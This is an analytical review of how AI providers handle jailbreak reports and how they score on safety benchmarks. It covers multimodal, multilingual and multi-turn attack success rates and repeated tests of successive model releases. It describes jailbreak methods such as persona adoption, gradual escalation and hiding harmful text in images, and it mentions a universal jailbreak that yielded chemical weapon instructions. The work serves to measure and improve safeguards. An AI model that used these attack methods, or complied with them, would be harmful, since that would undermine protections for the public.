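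Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme. It argues that repairing them takes long-term work by people from several disciplines, and asks users to report bad replies through the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that defenders can block a whole class of jailbreaks with a few examples. The experiment by Peng, Michael and colleagues gives this some support, but it tested text jailbreaks on older models and did not include attackers who adapted to the new filter. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, users can also only flag individual replies in the product. Google's argument doesn't explain why a researcher with a serious jailbreak should have no way to describe the method.

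*From bugs to bypasses*, which UK AISI published in September 2025, presents its work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on how far ordinary disclosure practice suits AI. The two bodies suggest principles for bounties and unpaid disclosure programmes. Professional Security reports that these principles draw partly on UK AISI's experience judging a public contest to attack AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the two bodies considered OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties a potentially useful way to keep safeguards effective after a model's release.

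The position paper *Position* (2024) argues the opposite, that attempts to adapt existing processes are "doomed to fail", partly because it may be unclear who owns an AI vulnerability. For example, a jailbreak may work on several companies' models, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty agreements may prevent a researcher who reports it to one company from warning the others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent body that would notify all of them at once. That would address this objection, but a company could still ignore the warning.

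Government testers get much more access than the public. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, models without some of their restrictions, and the reasoning of its safety monitors, and it switched off account bans during the tests. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on the safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI responded by changing its products and policy enforcement and training its classifiers further. Some of the reported flaws were in the product's setup, which let harmful content in or out without a moderation check, and testing the model alone could not have found them. Anthropic gave testers similar access, including its classifiers' scores for each attempt.

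These accounts come from the companies, which choose what to publish, but OpenAI reports UK AISI's view that the company's safeguards became substantially stronger during the work.

Providers below the top tier seem to have fewer channels for reporting jailbreaks. Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which belong to the second tier if the top tier in August 2026 consists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, both exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave name no second-tier provider with a channel comparable to those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but they don't discuss Mistral, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

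A company without a channel may still have strong safeguards. Google excludes jailbreaks, so the division does not follow the tiers exactly. In summer 2026, an expert panel for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. Because the companies do not publish repair times, nobody outside them can check whether those with better channels also fix jailbreaks faster.

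## Benchmarks that compare providers at one date

A benchmark sends every model the same requests and scores all the replies with the same judge, so it measures differences between providers more directly than most attack studies do. The benchmarks of late 2025 and early 2026 all show large differences, but their results often differ on which provider has weaker safeguards.

### Ordinary and adversarial requests with pictures

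Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models with and without attacks in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*. The team, led by Fudan University in Shanghai, published a first version in January 2026. It covers seven models, of which five answer questions about pictures and text and two generate images. A second version covers six models and leaves out Doubao 1.8, from the Chinese company ByteDance.

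The ordinary test with pictures used 4,852 requests from four public sets. One set contains internet memes with an implied harmful message. Another pairs a harmless picture with a harmless text that together invite an unsafe answer. The adversarial test used 8,138 requests from three more public sets, including text jailbreaks adapted to pictures and picture-text pairs that other AI models had refined to get past safeguards. Qwen3Guard, an open safety classifier from Alibaba, classified the replies. A reply counted as safe if the model refused or wrote something harmless.

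The researchers also tested the five models with text alone. The table gives the percentage of safe replies. The first three columns are averages over the request sets, and the last is an average over 30 attacks on 100 requests.

| | Pictures, ordinary | Pictures, attacks | Text, ordinary | Text, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 92.1% | 97.2% | 91.6% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3-VL (Alibaba) | 83.3% | 78.9% | 80.2% | 33.4% |
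| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 82.5% | 75.4% | 88.1% | 41.2% |
| Doubao 1.8 (ByteDance) | 72.0% | 58.7% | 82.1% | 31.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 68.0% | 68.3% | 66.6% | 46.4% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that attacks made all the models much less safe with both text and pictures. Their figures support this for text, but with pictures only three of the five scores fell, by 4 to 13 points. GPT-5.2's score rose by 5 points and Grok's hardly changed. The two picture tests used different requests, so the change in score reflects how hard the requests were as well as the effect of the attacks.

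The picture attacks were also fixed in advance. The researchers left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies because generating the images is very slow and gives unstable results. The text attacks included several that adapt over a conversation, and these remained effective against every model. GPT-5.2's 97.2% therefore shows that it resists published picture attacks. The researchers think it reasonable to expect similar resistance to adaptive ones, but GPT-5.2's fall from 91.6% to 54.3% with text is a reason to doubt this.

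With pictures, the attacks seem to widen the gap between the best and worst models from 24 points to 39. Without Doubao, the gap would grow only to 29 points. The gap also varies greatly with the set of requests. All five models scored within 11 points of each other on the harmless-looking pairs of picture and text, but on the refined picture-text pairs, GPT-5.2 scored 98.5% and Doubao 41.7%, a difference of 57 points.

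The models' average safe rates differ by 23 points, but the gap is much smaller if an attacker tries all 30 text attacks on each request. GPT-5.2 withstood all of them on only 6% of the requests, Grok on 4%, Gemini on 2%, and Qwen3-VL and Doubao on none.

The models' ranking also changes. With text, Grok comes last on ordinary requests and second under attack. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL comes fourth on ordinary requests because it scored 45% on BBQ, which tests for bias with questions about social stereotypes. Averaged over the other four sets, it would come second with 89%, one point behind GPT-5.2 and ahead of Google's model.

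Some of the labels from the judge, Qwen3Guard, are hard to interpret. Under text attacks, it labelled 80.8% of GPT-5.2's replies as refusals but only 54.3% as safe, so it must have labelled at least 26.5% as both refusals and unsafe. GPT-5.2 may often have declined and then given harmful help, or the judge may have made many mistakes.

### The Resilience Gap

To isolate the effect of an attack, a test has to use the same requests with and without it. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, did this for a draft of MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, published in October 2025. They call the result the Resilience Gap:

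Resilience Gap = safe rate on ordinary requests − safe rate on the same requests under attack.

A system that gives safe replies to 90% of ordinary requests and 65% of attacked ones has a gap of 25 points.

In the text part of the benchmark, a program rewrote 1,200 requests using known jailbreak methods. The average safe rate of 39 systems fell from 79.9% to 60.1%. None of the 39 kept its original score, and 35 dropped by at least one of the benchmark's five grades.

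The picture part covers only five systems and two methods of attack. Its 400 requests combine 200 images with short questions or statements, such as a picture of a bleach container with the words "Should I drink this?". The average safe rate fell from 83.3% to 58.0% under attack. One of the five systems scored better under attack, so the finding that every system got worse applies only to text. MLCommons says it kept the picture part small to check that the method works before expanding it.

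The average also hides large differences between the five systems. One of the two attacks made one system give unsafe replies every time and never worked on another. The other attack lowered every system's score, by between 3% and 20%. A benchmark that used only that attack would have shown much smaller differences between the systems.

A system can have a small Resilience Gap and still be unsafe. In the text results, requests for sexual content had the smallest gap of the 12 kinds of harm, at 6.4 points. They also had the lowest safe rate under attack, 52.9%, because the systems already handled them badly without an attack.

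Part of the text gap may come from the judge. The error rates in the first section (29.7% of safe replies wrongly flagged, 17.1% of unsafe ones missed) come from requests that Goel and colleagues had rewritten as attacks. The judge can't have been that inaccurate on ordinary requests, because at those rates even a perfectly safe system would score only 70.3%, and the actual average was 79.9%.

Under attack, the judge flagged 39.9% of replies as unsafe. Solving the formula from the first section for the true rate gives

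(0.399 − 0.297) / (0.829 − 0.297) ≈ 0.19.

If the judge's error rates on a sample of 921 items hold for the full benchmark, about 19% of the replies under attack were really unsafe, close to the 20.1% that the judge flagged without attacks. The rates may not hold, but if the judge wrongly flags safe replies more often under attack, the true loss of safety could be much smaller than 19.8 points. The picture judge was more accurate, wrongly flagging 9.0% of safe replies and missing 5.5% of unsafe ones, but the researchers measured this only on ordinary requests.

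MLCommons' policy for benchmarks in development is to test only open-weight models and withhold their names. The results therefore show that systems differ but not which providers are weak, and they include no closed models.

### English and Mexican Spanish

Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, tested four named models in American English and Mexican Spanish. The researchers work at Appen, a company that sells data and human evaluation to AI developers. They used 363 harmful scenarios, each with a text-only version and a version with a picture, and had people translate them into Spanish. Nine native speakers of each language rated every reply in that language from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful).

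The researchers counted any rating above 1 as a successful attack, and the table gives the percentage of such ratings. This is a low threshold, since it includes replies that a rater found only mildly harmful.

| | English, text | English, picture | Spanish, text | Spanish, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 11.6% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 17.7% | 18.6% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
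| Qwen Omni (Alibaba) | 30.5% | 31.9% | 36.4% | 34.8% |
| Pixtral Large (Mistral) | 55.4% | 45.5% | 33.3% | 30.7% |

The models rank differently in English and Spanish. Pixtral is the most vulnerable model in English, and Qwen Omni is the most vulnerable in Spanish. Claude does better than GPT-5 in English, but the two are about equal in Spanish, at 11.4% and 11.2% across both kinds of input. But in both languages, the models from Anthropic and OpenAI do much better than those from Alibaba and Mistral.

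In this study, the gap between providers, measured from the best model to the worst, is smaller in Spanish than in English and smaller with pictures than with text. For text, the gap is 44 points in English and 26 in Spanish. For pictures, it is 35 points in English and 24 in Spanish. The ratio between the best and worst models is also smaller in Spanish and with pictures.

Ford and colleagues found that persuasion and role-play worked less well in Spanish than in English, while harmful images with an innocent caption worked better. They attribute this to safety training based mostly on English, which they think taught the models to recognise English persuasion but affected images less. However, such training should make persuasion and role-play fail more often in English than in Spanish, and the researchers found the opposite.

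A simpler explanation is that some models understand Spanish less well, so their harmful answers are less useful. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes this effect in two other models, PALO and PARROT. Attacks using harmful text in pictures succeeded less often in other languages than in English, but the models rarely refused. Instead, they seem to have failed to read or understand the text. If the same applies to Pixtral, its improvement in Spanish is not a sign of better safeguards. Counting its refusals in each language would help settle this.

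The raters are another possible cause, since different people rated the English and Spanish replies. Ford and colleagues argue that a more lenient Spanish panel would have lowered every model's rate, but Qwen Omni's rose. This rules out a uniform difference between the panels, but not one that varies with the kind of reply. Having the same bilingual raters judge both sets could separate the effect of the language from that of the panel.

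The scenario also affected the results more than the model did, so a different set of 363 scenarios could change the rates considerably, even with the same models and raters.

### Text-only rankings

Text-only comparisons cover more companies. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute published scores for eight companies on HELM AIR, a Stanford benchmark with a maximum score of 1. The table gives each company's average score and its scores in two of the four risk categories used to calculate the average.

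| | Average | System and operational risks | Content safety risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 235B | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.5-Air | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
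| xAI, Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

If the top tier is OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, these scores only partly fit the idea that top-tier providers have better safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic lead, but Alibaba's open-weight model scores above Google's. Meta scores slightly below Google on average but above it on content safety. In the Fudan-led tests, Alibaba's model also scored slightly above Google's with pictures, but lower under text attacks.

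The spread again depends on what the test covers. The best and worst companies' scores differ by 0.70 on system and operational risks and by 0.37 on content safety. The models also differ in age and size. DeepSeek's R1 first appeared in January 2025, eight months before Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GLM-4.5-Air is the smaller version of GLM-4.5. A low score may therefore reflect the choice of model as much as the company's current safeguards.

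### Single requests and whole conversations

An attacker whose first request fails can rephrase it or work towards the goal over several messages. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared such repeated attempts with single requests on 15 closed models. They work at Cisco, which sells AI Defense, a product for testing and protecting AI systems, and so benefits if customers conclude that the models' own safeguards are not enough. The tests they describe use only text.

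Each model received 2,006 single prompts. In the conversations, the attacker could respond to refusals, adopt a persona or escalate gradually. The table gives attack success rates for nine of the models, based on labels from Cisco's own evaluation process.

| | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 4.7% | 23.5% |
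| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning (xAI) | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning (xAI) | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova Micro (Amazon) | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok without reasoning are almost tied on single prompts, but in conversations Nova 2 Lite has the lowest rate of all 15 models and Grok without reasoning has the highest. Google's Gemini 3 Pro does much better than every Amazon Nova model on single prompts and much worse in conversations.

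Conversations widen the gap between the highest and lowest rates from 63 points to 80, but reduce the ratio between them from 30 to 11.

The settings of a single model can matter as much as the choice of company. Turning on reasoning, in which the model works through a problem before answering, cut Grok's rate in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini had a rate of 12.2%, about half that of the full GPT-5.4. A benchmark that tests only one model and one setting per company does not measure these differences.

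The two tests don't show that Amazon's models become safer as a conversation continues, because Conley and Chang used different material in each and counted the 6,986 attacks within the conversations rather than the 1,456 conversations. If four attacks in a conversation failed and the fifth succeeded, the attack success rate would be 20%, although the attacker got what they wanted. Conley and Chang also treated each attack as an independent trial when they calculated margins of error. Attacks in the same conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together, so the true margins are likely to be wider.

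Multimodal models are also vulnerable to repeated attacks. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran 11,700 evaluations on six such models in *MUSE*. Direct text requests succeeded only 3.1% of the time by a strict measure and 4.4% by a looser one, while attacks that revised the request step by step succeeded far more often. Switching between types of input from one message to the next did not consistently help the attacker. A benchmark that adds pictures but sends each request only once may therefore miss a weakness to repeated attacks that is bigger than the one it was designed to find.

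### From spread to divergence

OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored better than xAI's Grok in the comparisons that named both, whether they used text or pictures, single requests or conversations. Because the difference appears across so many requests and judges, it is unlikely to come from any one of them. Google's position is much less certain. Its models ranked second of five on ordinary text requests in the Fudan-led study, below Alibaba's on HELM AIR, and near the bottom in Cisco's conversation tests. A ranking by how hard an attack is for an expert, such as FAR.AI's, may differ again.

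A single benchmark of this kind can't show divergence, because it measures the differences between providers only once. Combining benchmarks from different dates doesn't solve this. Three of the models in the Fudan-led study of January 2026 also appear in Cisco's report of May 2026. The table shows the percentage of text attacks that succeeded. An attack counts as successful if Qwen3Guard did not label the reply safe.

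| | Ma and colleagues, January 2026 | Conley and Chang, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.8% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 53.6% | 43.5% with reasoning, 88.3% without |
| Highest minus lowest | 13 points | 50 or 65 points |

Both studies tested the same three models, but the spread among these providers was about four or five times as large in the later study, four months after the first. The companies may have adjusted their services in the meantime, but the different attacks, requests and judges are a much likelier cause. Other pairs of studies would suggest that the spread had shrunk. It was 53 points on HELM AIR in October 2025 and 25 points on ordinary text requests in the Fudan-led study three months later.

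To measure divergence, researchers would have to test successive models from the same companies with the same requests, judge and kind of access. They would also need some new attacks at each date, since a provider may have patched the old ones. Ford and colleagues did part of this by reusing the scenarios from an earlier Appen test of the four models' predecessors.

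## Repeated tests of successive model releases

Appen gave the same prompts, with and without pictures, to two successive models from each of four companies. Other repeated tests each cover a single company's models, including a study of four generations of Google's Gemma and the safety scores that OpenAI publishes with its releases.

### Appen's two rounds of testing

*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2025) describes the first round, which took place in May and June 2025. A team of 26 testers wrote 726 prompts asking for help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. The prompts formed 363 pairs, each with one version that included a picture and one that was text only. If a model refused, the testers could revise the prompt and try again. Seventeen people then rated the harmfulness of four models' replies from 1 to 5, without knowing which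 model had written them.

For *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), Ford, Van Doren and Dix sent the same 726 prompts to a newer model from each company, and 12 people rated the replies. The two rounds produced 82,256 ratings. As in Appen's comparison of English and Mexican Spanish, the ASR is the share of ratings above 1, so a rating of 2 (mildly harmful) counts as a successful attack. The table gives the ASR for each company's older and newer model.

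| | All prompts | With pictures | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 19% → 27% | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 (Anthropic) | 9% → 19% | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large (Mistral) | 62% → 55% | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni (Alibaba) | 39% → 34% | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% |

These rates come from the appendix, and the main text gives different ones for the first round. For example, GPT-4o's rate on text prompts is 4.3% in the main text instead of 30%, and Pixtral 12B's rate on picture prompts is 72% instead of 61%. The counts of ratings in the 2025 paper support the appendix in both cases. The exception is Claude Sonnet 3.5, whose overall rate is 9% in the appendix but 11% according to the counts in both papers.

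### How the spread changed

Ford and colleagues do not calculate the spread between the companies, but it follows from their rates.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Range, all prompts | 53 points | 36 points |
| Standard deviation, all prompts | 20 points | 13 points |
| Ratio of highest to lowest, all prompts | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| Range, prompts with pictures | 56 points | 31 points |
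| Range, text-only prompts | 51 points | 40 points |

The four companies converged on all these measures, and more with pictures than with text. Using 11% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 changes little, since the range still falls from about 52 percentage points to 36.

Taken at face value, the companies became more alike mainly because the safest ones got worse. The rate for Anthropic, the safest company, rose by 10 points, while the rate for Mistral, the least safe, fell by 7, so Anthropic accounted for more than half of the narrowing. OpenAI, the second safest, also got worse.

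### Did the safest models get worse?

The answer depends on how harmful a reply has to be to count. Ford and colleagues report how many ratings each model received at each level, so readers can recalculate the rates with stricter thresholds.

| | Rated 2 or higher | Rated 3 or higher | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19.2% → 26.6% | 15.2% → 12.7% | 9.4% → 5.5% |
| Anthropic | 10.7% → 19.1% | 5.7% → 8.2% | 3.2% → 4.4% |
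| Mistral | 62.4% → 54.9% | 53.4% → 43.4% | 37.6% → 29.2% |
| Alibaba | 38.6% → 33.9% | 30.9% → 26.9% | 20.5% → 18.2% |
| Range | 51.7 → 35.8 points | 47.6 → 35.2 points | 34.3 → 24.7 points |

The range narrows at every threshold, but for different reasons. When only ratings of 3 or higher are counted, OpenAI improved, Anthropic got worse by 2.5 points, and Mistral's 10-point improvement accounts for most of the narrowing. The rise in OpenAI's rate comes entirely from replies that raters called mildly harmful.

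A change of raters could have caused much of that rise. The statistical analysis includes 29 raters, 17 from the first round plus 12 from the second, so apparently nobody rated replies in both. If the new raters were more likely to rate a borderline reply as mildly harmful, the rates would rise most for models with many borderline replies and less for models like Pixtral, whose replies are often plainly harmful. A stricter panel could narrow the range even if no model had changed.

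Appen's comparison of English and Mexican Spanish provides a rough check, because nine English speakers in that study rated the same four newer models on the same scenarios. Averaged over text and pictures, their ratings gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a rate of 11%, GPT-5 18%, Qwen Omni 31% and Pixtral Large 50%. The rates for Claude and GPT-5 are about 8 points lower than in the second round, a difference as large as the supposed decline in safety, and almost equal the first-round rates of the older models. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is 39 points, still well below the first round's 52, because Pixtral Large does better than Pixtral 12B whichever panel rates it.

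This check isn't decisive, because the models may have written new replies for the later study and the two panels may share members. Asking the second panel to rate a sample of first-round replies would be a better test.

Ford and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between raters and between prompts. If nobody rated both sets of models, it can't distinguish a stricter panel from a less safe set of models. The researchers acknowledge that the fitting procedure stopped before it reached a final solution. The early stop doesn't affect the rates in the tables, which are simple shares of the ratings.

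Chance variation in the replies is a smaller concern. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that when a model answered each prompt ten times, the scores for nearly one prompt in five ranged from the minimum to the maximum. Appen collected only one reply per prompt, so the result for any single prompt is unreliable. Over 726 prompts, though, the measured rate would typically differ from a true rate of 20% by only about 1.5 points.

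### Fewer refusals

Models can also become more harmful by this measure because they refuse less. Ford and colleagues' own data contradict their claim that the Claude models had the highest rates of default refusal in both rounds and that this explains their safety. The table gives the share of ratings that marked a reply as a default refusal, and how many of the remaining ratings were above 1.

| | Default refusals | Harmful share of other ratings |
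|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 62.8% → 0.4% | 52% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 12.9% → 1.4% | 12% → 19% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 2.1% → 0.8% | 64% → 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 31.1% → 40.0% | 56% → 56% |

GPT-4o refused most often in the first round, and Qwen Omni did in the second. The statistical model's estimates are consistent with this, with GPT-4o having an 83% chance of refusing a prompt with a picture and Claude Sonnet 3.5 at most 3%. Claude's rates of harmful responses are low mostly because it answers harmlessly rather than refusing.

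The drop in refusals more than explains the rise for OpenAI. GPT-4o refused most prompts, but when it did answer, more than half of the ratings were above 1. GPT-5 answered nearly everything, and about a quarter of the ratings were above 1. OpenAI deliberately made this change by training GPT-5 with safe-completions, a method meant to replace flat refusals with safe answers. Whether GPT-5 is less safe than GPT-4o depends on how one weighs many mildly harmful replies against fewer but worse ones.

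For Anthropic, by contrast, refusals account for only about 2 of the 8.5 points by which the rate rose. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused as often as its predecessor and its other replies had stayed the same, its rate would have been 16.9% instead of 19.1%. The rest of the rise must come from changes in the answers or the raters.

### Different products and fixed prompts

Two of the four pairs, Mistral's and Alibaba's, are not clearly an older and a newer version of the same product. Pixtral Large is a bigger model than Pixtral 12B, so the change between them may reflect size more than time. Qwen Omni takes sound and video, while Qwen VL Plus is a vision-language model. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models are more clearly successors, narrowed only slightly, from 8.6 points to 7.5. Most of the convergence therefore depends on whether the Mistral and Alibaba pairs count as successive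 releases.

The prompts may have favoured the newer models, because testers had revised some of them until they worked on the older ones. This could explain part of the improvement by Mistral and Alibaba. It also makes the higher rates for the newer OpenAI and Anthropic models harder to dismiss, since any such bias would have lowered those rates.

Two rounds of testing also can't show what happened between them. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) gives an example using a different measure, the gap between how well models' code works and how secure it is. For the Chinese developers Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot, this gap widened in the middle generation, then became smaller in the newest models than it had been in the first. Comparing only the first and newest models would have missed the widening.

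Appen's results are decent evidence that the range narrowed between these eight models. They are weak evidence that the safest companies got worse, and they don't show whether providers in general are converging.

### Text and pictures in the two rounds

In the first round, text-only prompts did slightly better on average than prompts with pictures (35% compared with 31%), although Ford and colleagues had expected pictures to make attacks more effective. The later paper states in its discussion that text-only prompts did better against every model, but Qwen VL Plus was much more vulnerable to prompts with pictures (47% compared with 31%).

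By the second round, the difference between text and picture prompts had almost disappeared for three of the four companies. For each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Omni, the two rates were within 2 percentage points of each other. The difference grew for Mistral, whose Pixtral 12B had been about equally vulnerable to both, while Pixtral Large had a rate of 60% with text and 50% with pictures.

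Text-only tests can miss large changes in a model's safeguards. From OpenAI's GPT-4o to GPT-5, the rate fell by 4 points with text but rose by 18 points with pictures. Refusals probably explain most of the difference. GPT-4o had an estimated 83% chance of refusing prompts with pictures and only a 40% chance with text, so OpenAI's model lost more protection on pictures when it stopped refusing.

The prompts with pictures provide little evidence about attacks that hide the whole request in an image. In 211 of the 363 prompts, the testers combined a harmless picture with harmful typed text, so a text-only safeguard could have caught the request. Another 63 paired a harmful picture with harmless text, and only 89 had the harmful words in the picture.

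### Four generations of Gemma

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. It used a program that starts from 400 harmful requests, varies how it disguises them and keeps the most successful attack of each type. The program ran three times against each model, with different random starting points. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, judged the replies, and an attack counted as successful if the reply was harmful and not a refusal. The last column gives the success rate for the 400 requests without any disguise.

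| | Parameters | Input | ASR, evolved attacks | ASR, plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (2024) | 7 billion | Text | 21.3% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 (2024) | 9 billion | Text | 19.0% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | 12 billion | Text and images | 33.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | 31 billion | Text and images | 12.3% | 4.6% |

Gemma 3 did worst in every run, with rates of 32.9% to 35.2%, compared with 9.7% to 30.6% for Gemma 2 and 7.5% to 14.8% for Gemma 4. However, three runs per model are too few to show a statistically significant difference between two models. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, and two of them put the three highest rates in one group and the three lowest in the other. Chance alone would therefore produce such a result 10% of the time, above the usual limit of 5%.

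In the first version of the paper, Mitra reported statistical significance because of a programming error. Mitra also counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, which put Gemma 3's success rate at 68.7%. The second version corrected both errors, and the order of the four models stayed the same.

The results from the plain requests support the finding that Gemma 3 was less safe than Gemma 2, because they don't depend on how well the program searched for attacks. They still rely on the judge's labels, and when a larger language model checked 46 replies that the judge had labelled harmful, it agreed on 34.

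Gemma 3 was the first Gemma generation to accept images, and Mitra suggests that the new design may have disturbed the model's safety training. This is plausible even though all the attacks were typed, because visual training can also weaken refusals of typed requests. But Gemma 4 also accepts images and was the safest of the four, so adding vision need not make a model less safe. Mitra lists other possible causes, such as different training data, changes in safety training, and greater capability, which gives the attacking program more to exploit. Separating these from the effect of vision would require a version of Gemma 3 trained without images but otherwise in the same way.

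The changes also varied by type of request. Attacks asking for help with cybercrime succeeded 83.3% of the time on Gemma 3 and 1.9% on Gemma 4. The success rate of attacks asking for misinformation rose from 16.7% on Gemma 2 to 79.6% on Gemma 3, then fell to 52.8% on Gemma 4. A test limited to cybercrime would therefore have overstated how much Gemma 4's safeguards had improved overall.

Mitra also replayed the attacks developed against each generation on the other three, and only 1.4% to 7.9% succeeded. Each attack more likely exploited peculiarities of one model. Google may have patched newer models against specific older attacks, but attacks developed on newer generations also rarely worked on Gemma 1, which Google could not have patched against them.

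Attacks developed against other Gemma generations succeeded at most 6.7% of the time on Gemma 3, while attacks developed against Gemma 3 itself succeeded 33.7% of the time. A researcher who reused a fixed set of attacks from Gemma 2 would therefore have thought Gemma 3 fairly safe. Appen's prompts may have the same weakness, although people wrote them for four models rather than one.

### Scores in successive system cards

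Providers report safety tests of new models in documents called system cards. One test in OpenAI's cards gives the model prohibited requests that combine text and images. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives results for five versions. The table shows these results converted to percentages of unsafe replies, with the image test averaged over its six subjects. It also includes a test of text jailbreaks.

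| | Images, average | Images, self-harm | Text jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 2.0% | 6.4% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 Instant, August 2025 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 1.0% | 4.0% | 2.4% |

The averages are low and change little, but results on self-harm got worse. OpenAI acknowledges this for GPT-5.1 Thinking and says it is working on improvements. The Instant versions also got worse on self-harm with each release, although they became much better at resisting text jailbreaks.

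Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment*, a blog post from a company that makes AI testing tools, reports that OpenAI's next card gives GPT-5.2 Instant a jailbreak score equivalent to 12.2% unsafe replies. Over four versions, the rate for this product line thus fell from 31.7% to 2.4% and then rose to 12.2%. The measured gap between OpenAI and another provider could therefore vary widely depending on which version is compared.

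Older image scores appear to contradict Appen's results. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores that amount to 2.8% unsafe replies for GPT-4o and 1.2% for GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI's rate therefore fell on this test but tripled on Appen's prompts. The tests used different requests, and OpenAI's graders look for violations of its policies, so they may pass many replies that Appen's raters called mildly harmful. Appen's figures also show an improvement for OpenAI when only ratings of 3 or higher count, though they don't break down severity by prompt type for GPT-5.

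It is unclear whether OpenAI's image test stayed the same. The cards describe it in the same words, but the scores for what seems to be the same model vary. On self-harm, GPT-5 Thinking has 0.4% unsafe replies on Wizwand's page and 2.4% in the GPT-5.1 card. An earlier card on sensitive conversations gives the October version of GPT-5 a score equivalent to 0.6% unsafe replies, compared with 2.5% in the GPT-5.1 card. Differences of about 2 percentage points between cards may therefore not reflect a real change in the models. The rise to 6.4% for GPT-5.1 Thinking is larger, and both scores in that comparison come from the same card.

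Results on the jailbreak test vary far more. The card on sensitive conversations reports 3.3% to 7.4% unsafe replies for the August version, depending on the subject, and the GPT-5.1 card reports 31.7%. If both cards refer to the same model, OpenAI must have changed the requests, the jailbreaks or the grading between the two cards.

OpenAI openly replaced its main test of typed requests. Recent models had scored almost perfectly on the old test, so OpenAI considered it no longer useful for measuring small changes. According to OpenAI, the new test consists of difficult conversations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. This makes the test harder, but it also favours new models, because if a test contains mostly cases that an old model got wrong, a new model can score better simply by making different mistakes.

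Some repeated tests overlap with training. OpenAI used parts of the same data to train GPT-5.2 and to test its resistance to prompt injections. The company acknowledges that the nearly perfect results don't show how well the model would resist new attacks.

The largest recent change in OpenAI's figures is in cybersecurity. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model from September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that refusal training improved, but one company's figures on one subject can't show whether its lead over other providers grew.

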